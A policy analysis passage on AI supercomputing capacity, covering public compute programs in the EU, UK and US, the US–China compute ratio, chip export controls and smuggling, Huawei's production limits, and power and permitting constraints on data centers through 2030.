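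European governments are spending more, but they are spreading the money over many sites. The European Union has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centers that serve researchers and companies, according to the website veda.ng. Total investment through the EU's supercomputing program is €10 billion for 2021–2027, according to the same site. The EU also plans larger "gigafactories", which the European Commission originally planned to equip with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the EU planned to build seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion. That is roughly €4 billion per site, less than the estimated cost of Colossus's hardware alone.

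Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million for machines in Cambridge and Bristol. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, the government pledged more than £1 billion in 2025 to help make the program 20 times as large by 2030. That growth, about 1.8 times a year, would only match the historical rate for public clusters and is well below the rate for companies.

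### Subsidized access to company machines

Governments can also help researchers use hardware that companies already own. The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers computing time, models and data from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. NSF credits the partnership with enabling work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". One of NAIRR's stated goals is to advance AI interpretability, security and trust. This goal is closer to Pilz and colleagues' concern about scrutiny than most of the Genesis Mission is.

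Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the permanent version. According to GrantExec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, this money is for operations and coordination and can't buy computers or fund research directly. NSF has announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional AI infrastructure.

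NAIRR's legal and financial basis is still weak. The CREATE AI Act would write it into law, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the bill as passed by the full committee. But the Computing Research Association objected in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill authorized no specific funding level and relied on private support. Without money from Congress, NSF would have to take funds from other research, and donations probably wouldn't fill the gap.

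Donations so far are small by the industry's standards. Microsoft has offered Genesis Mission researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, which Burt counts as part of "a mere drop in the bucket". At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, the full amount would pay for 4,000 chips for five to seven months. That could still be very useful for hundreds of small projects. Researchers who want to criticize the donor's products may prefer public money.

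### Leaving frontier training to companies

The argument for not competing at all is based on cost. Pilz and colleagues' trend implied that the leading system's hardware would cost $14 billion in June 2026, and that this figure would nearly double every year. NSF's entire budget was about $9 billion in 2024. A government that matched the leader once would have to spend far more to match it again two years later, and it would still need engineers whom companies can pay much better. On this view, universities should concentrate on smaller experiments, new ideas and the study of models that companies have trained.

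Cost is a persuasive argument against building a public copy of Colossus 2, but not against machines like Horizon, which can support training experiments that most universities could never afford to run on rented computers. Relying on company-owned supercomputers also leaves companies in control of what outsiders may examine. If governments do so, they will need to guarantee researchers or auditors access to closed models by law, since buying more chips cannot provide it.

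## Will chip export controls and electricity supply preserve the US lead?

Pilz and colleagues forecast that the United States will probably lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years, until about 2031. American companies were already strong in the businesses that buy these machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the global cloud market in 2019, and American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database. The US also dominates the design of AI chips and several of the inputs that chip factories need, and the White House had said it wanted the country to stay ahead.

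Sanders and his co-authors treat export controls, the rules that restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, as a source of US leverage. They describe the existing controls on China and note that Washington could refuse chips to foreign projects that threatened American dominance. They do not argue for a particular rule or say how strict the controls must be for the forecast to hold.

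The forecast is fairly safe, because the US lead could shrink a great deal without disappearing. If the US starts with 7.7 times China's compute, China's total must grow 40% faster than America's every year to catch up in six years. If the US starts with 4.8 times as much, China's total must grow 30% faster. Both starting points come from the study's data.

### How big the lead is

Sanders and co-authors write that the American total is "almost 9 times" the Chinese one, but their figures don't support this. The ratio of their totals is 7.7 in H100-equivalents, and rounding can't explain the difference. In 16-bit operations, the ratio is 4.8.

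The two ratios differ because only the H100-equivalents count the extra speed that some chips reach at 8 bits. Suppose two clusters each match 1,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only one has chips that double their speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does. That cluster counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents and the other as 500. If every chip were one of these two types, the published totals would imply that chips with the doubling supplied about 85% of American performance but only about 15% of Chinese performance.

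Part of that contrast may come from incomplete records. Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip or the precision of the advertised speed, and a system with only a 16-bit speed on record would look as if it ran no faster at 8 bits. The lower ratio avoids this problem, but it ignores any real advantage American systems have at 8 bits.

Later estimates mostly fall toward the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives customs-based shares of 72% for the US and about 10% for China, a ratio of about seven. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The gap is much smaller in the power capacity of data centers of all kinds. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts in the US and more than 24 in China.

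| Measure | Date | US total divided by China's |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded 16-bit performance (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 4.8 |
| Recorded H100-equivalents (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 7.7 |
| AI compute added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | about 7 |
| AI compute (Parrack) | October 2026 | 9 |
| Power capacity of all data centers (Everlyn and colleagues) | end of 2026 | 2.3 |

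The supercomputer study includes almost none of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It covers about 2,000 of at least 200,000 A800s and H800s, and none of roughly a million H20s. If each H20 counts as a seventh of an H100, a million of them would equal about 143,000 H100s, more than the study recorded for all of China. The comparison with IDC's national estimate suggests that better coverage of other Chinese systems makes up for such gaps, but the dataset is still a poor guide to which chips China relies on.

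Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Pilz and colleagues mention that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in a year. Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If smuggled chips were a third of the total and a count missed all of them, a measured ratio of US to Chinese compute of 7.7 would correspond to a true ratio of about 5.

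Trade records offer some support for smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it covers only one route and doesn't prove what was in the shipments.

### Export policy since the study

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI diffusion framework, which extended licensing to much of the world. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the framework governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, a month after Pilz and colleagues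 cited it as an example of American leverage.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the controls on China itself. Its default had been to refuse licenses for chips like Nvidia's H200, but it began to judge applications case by case and capped sales to China at half of a product's US sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the export threshold.

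The effect depends on how many chips China buys. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That seems plausible, because three million H200s have about the same raw speed as three million H100s, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

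The US tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centers, because the controls applied mainly to shipping hardware. An interim rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-headquartered buyers. This revives part of the diffusion framework's approach to third countries, but applies it to far fewer of them.

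Enforcement has been uneven. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, officials stalled for months on sanctioning Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist on November 23, after the delay became public.

Some members of Congress want to give the administration less discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which would address smuggling more directly.

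### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, is far from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much slower, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

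Huawei's immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Later in the decade, it will matter more that Huawei's processors are weaker. Export controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, have left China's leading chip factory with about half the transistor density of the process Nvidia is adopting.

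On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would have to increase production thirteenfold to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, a far larger increase than it plans. The Council on Foreign Relations overstates the gap when it claims that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's production.

Under these limits, one of China's largest AI data centers has far less computing power than Colossus 2 in the US. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, then inferred the chips inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much, and has since grown to about 18 times as much, based on the end-of-November figure in Epoch AI's data center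 database. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China doesn't seem to have a rival to the largest American sites.

### Would tighter controls backfire?

Supporters of tight controls argue that compute is America's most durable advantage. In a May 2025 RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere*, Heim argued that good Chinese models did not show that the controls had failed. A country with more compute can run more experiments and serve more users, even if its best model is no better than a rival's. Parrack extends the argument to AI systems that do research, since the country with more chips can run more of them at once.

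Anthropic has also pressed for tighter controls. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic argued Chinese companies were catching up quickly through unauthorized distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models. This is a weaker argument for chip controls than Heim's, since a company can collect a competitor's outputs without owning many advanced chips. But more compute would help the company train on those outputs and serve the resulting model.

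Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others reply that controls push China toward self-reliance and give up the influence that comes from supplying it. Controls also cost American companies revenue. At an assumed $30,000 each, three million H200s would bring in $90 billion. Chinese chips may also be more competitive than their raw speed suggests. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, the high-memory version of the Ascend 950 would offer about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for running finished models.

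But more American sales would probably do little to slow Huawei in the next few years. Memory supply, not demand, limits its output, and Beijing has been trying to do without American chips even when it could buy them. The objection is stronger over a decade or more, because guaranteed demand encourages Chinese firms to invest in memory, factories and software. Software is a weakness today. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips where they can get them.

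Rhodium Group has modeled both policies. It compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its "transactional" scenario, the US lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the US stops smuggling and unlicensed rental, and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows the American advantage in 2030.

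| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

The US stays ahead in all four cases, which supports the forecast by Pilz and colleagues. If the self-sufficiency objection is entirely right, and strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese chipmaking while permissive ones prevent it, the American advantage in the table would be five times in 2030 under either policy. The strict policy would still have given the US a larger advantage in 2027, about 12 times instead of 7, but it would also have led to lost sales and a stronger Chinese industry after 2030. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two.

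### Electricity and the 2030 extrapolation

Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit the growth of AI supercomputers before chips or money do. Extending the trends from Colossus to June 2030, they projected a machine that would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production, and technology companies were already announcing investments of similar size. But 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site used even a few gigawatts.

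So far, power demand has grown faster than the trend. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. If demand had doubled every 12 to 13 months, as the trend implies, the leading system would have needed about 780 to 850 megawatts by September 2026. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts that month, counting only the computing equipment. Adding 10% for cooling and power losses, as the study does, gives about 1,040 megawatts, roughly a quarter to a third above the trend. The largest site's power demand could now double only every 14 or 15 months and still reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

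One fast-growing site doesn't show that the US has enough electricity nationwide. In an earlier RAND report, *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), Pilz, Heim and Yusuf Mahmood extrapolated global power demand from AI data centers to 68 gigawatts in 2027 and 327 gigawatts in 2030. They warned that companies unable to find power in the US might build abroad. Their estimate is a projection of demand that assumes chip supply keeps growing exponentially, and the industry may build less.

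Epoch AI's analysts were more optimistic in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025), arguing that gas, solar power and more flexible use of the grid could meet the demand because AI companies can afford to pay extra. The figures for Colossus support the point about cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power would cost about $210 million a year, while its hardware costs $1.75 billion a year when spread over four years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined cost by only about a tenth. Delay is a more serious threat than price, because companies can't always get transformers or permits on time, even if they pay more.

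China can add power more easily than the US, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that its building program could help it narrow the gap in AI. But Chinese chips use electricity less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the site's computing equipment, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,200 at Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 as Cottier and Bye described it, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts and 1.5 million of the Ascend 910C chips it uses at Horinger. China could probably supply the power, but the chips would equal Huawei's entire production for 2026. Abundant electricity will help China much more if it can also import or make enough chips.

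### Permits, grid connections and local opposition

A president can change federal permitting more quickly than any other part of the problem. In July 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to speed up approvals for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available. But local governments still control most zoning, and faster permits don't increase the supply of turbines or transmission lines.

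Connecting a large site to the grid can take years because the operator has to check that it can serve the site during the few hours of highest demand. Researchers at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year. Texas adopted a version of this idea in 2025, requiring large new users to accept cuts in an emergency. In October 2025 the Department of Energy also asked federal regulators to set national rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts, with faster treatment for flexible ones. States have traditionally overseen such connections, so national rules could speed up connections but also lead to legal disputes.

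Companies can avoid much of the wait by generating their own power. xAI used portable gas turbines at Colossus, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but the Colossus figures suggest that a company would often accept the extra cost to start a year earlier.

Households may also pay for data centers through their electricity bills. In PJM, the largest American grid region, the price generators receive for promising to be available rose about ninefold between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, partly because of expected demand from data centers. Regulators can require data center owners to pay for new power lines and commit to minimum payments, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a project fails. These rules make projects more expensive, but they may be necessary to keep public support. Rhodium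 Group reports that the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections amid a growing backlash against data center construction.

If opposition or slow grid connections block sites at home, American companies can build in countries with spare power. Epoch AI's older dataset lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. At full capacity, planned for 2030, it would have roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for that year's leading system. A site like this would reduce the share of AI supercomputers located in the United States, but Washington would still have considerable control over its use through American operators and export licenses.
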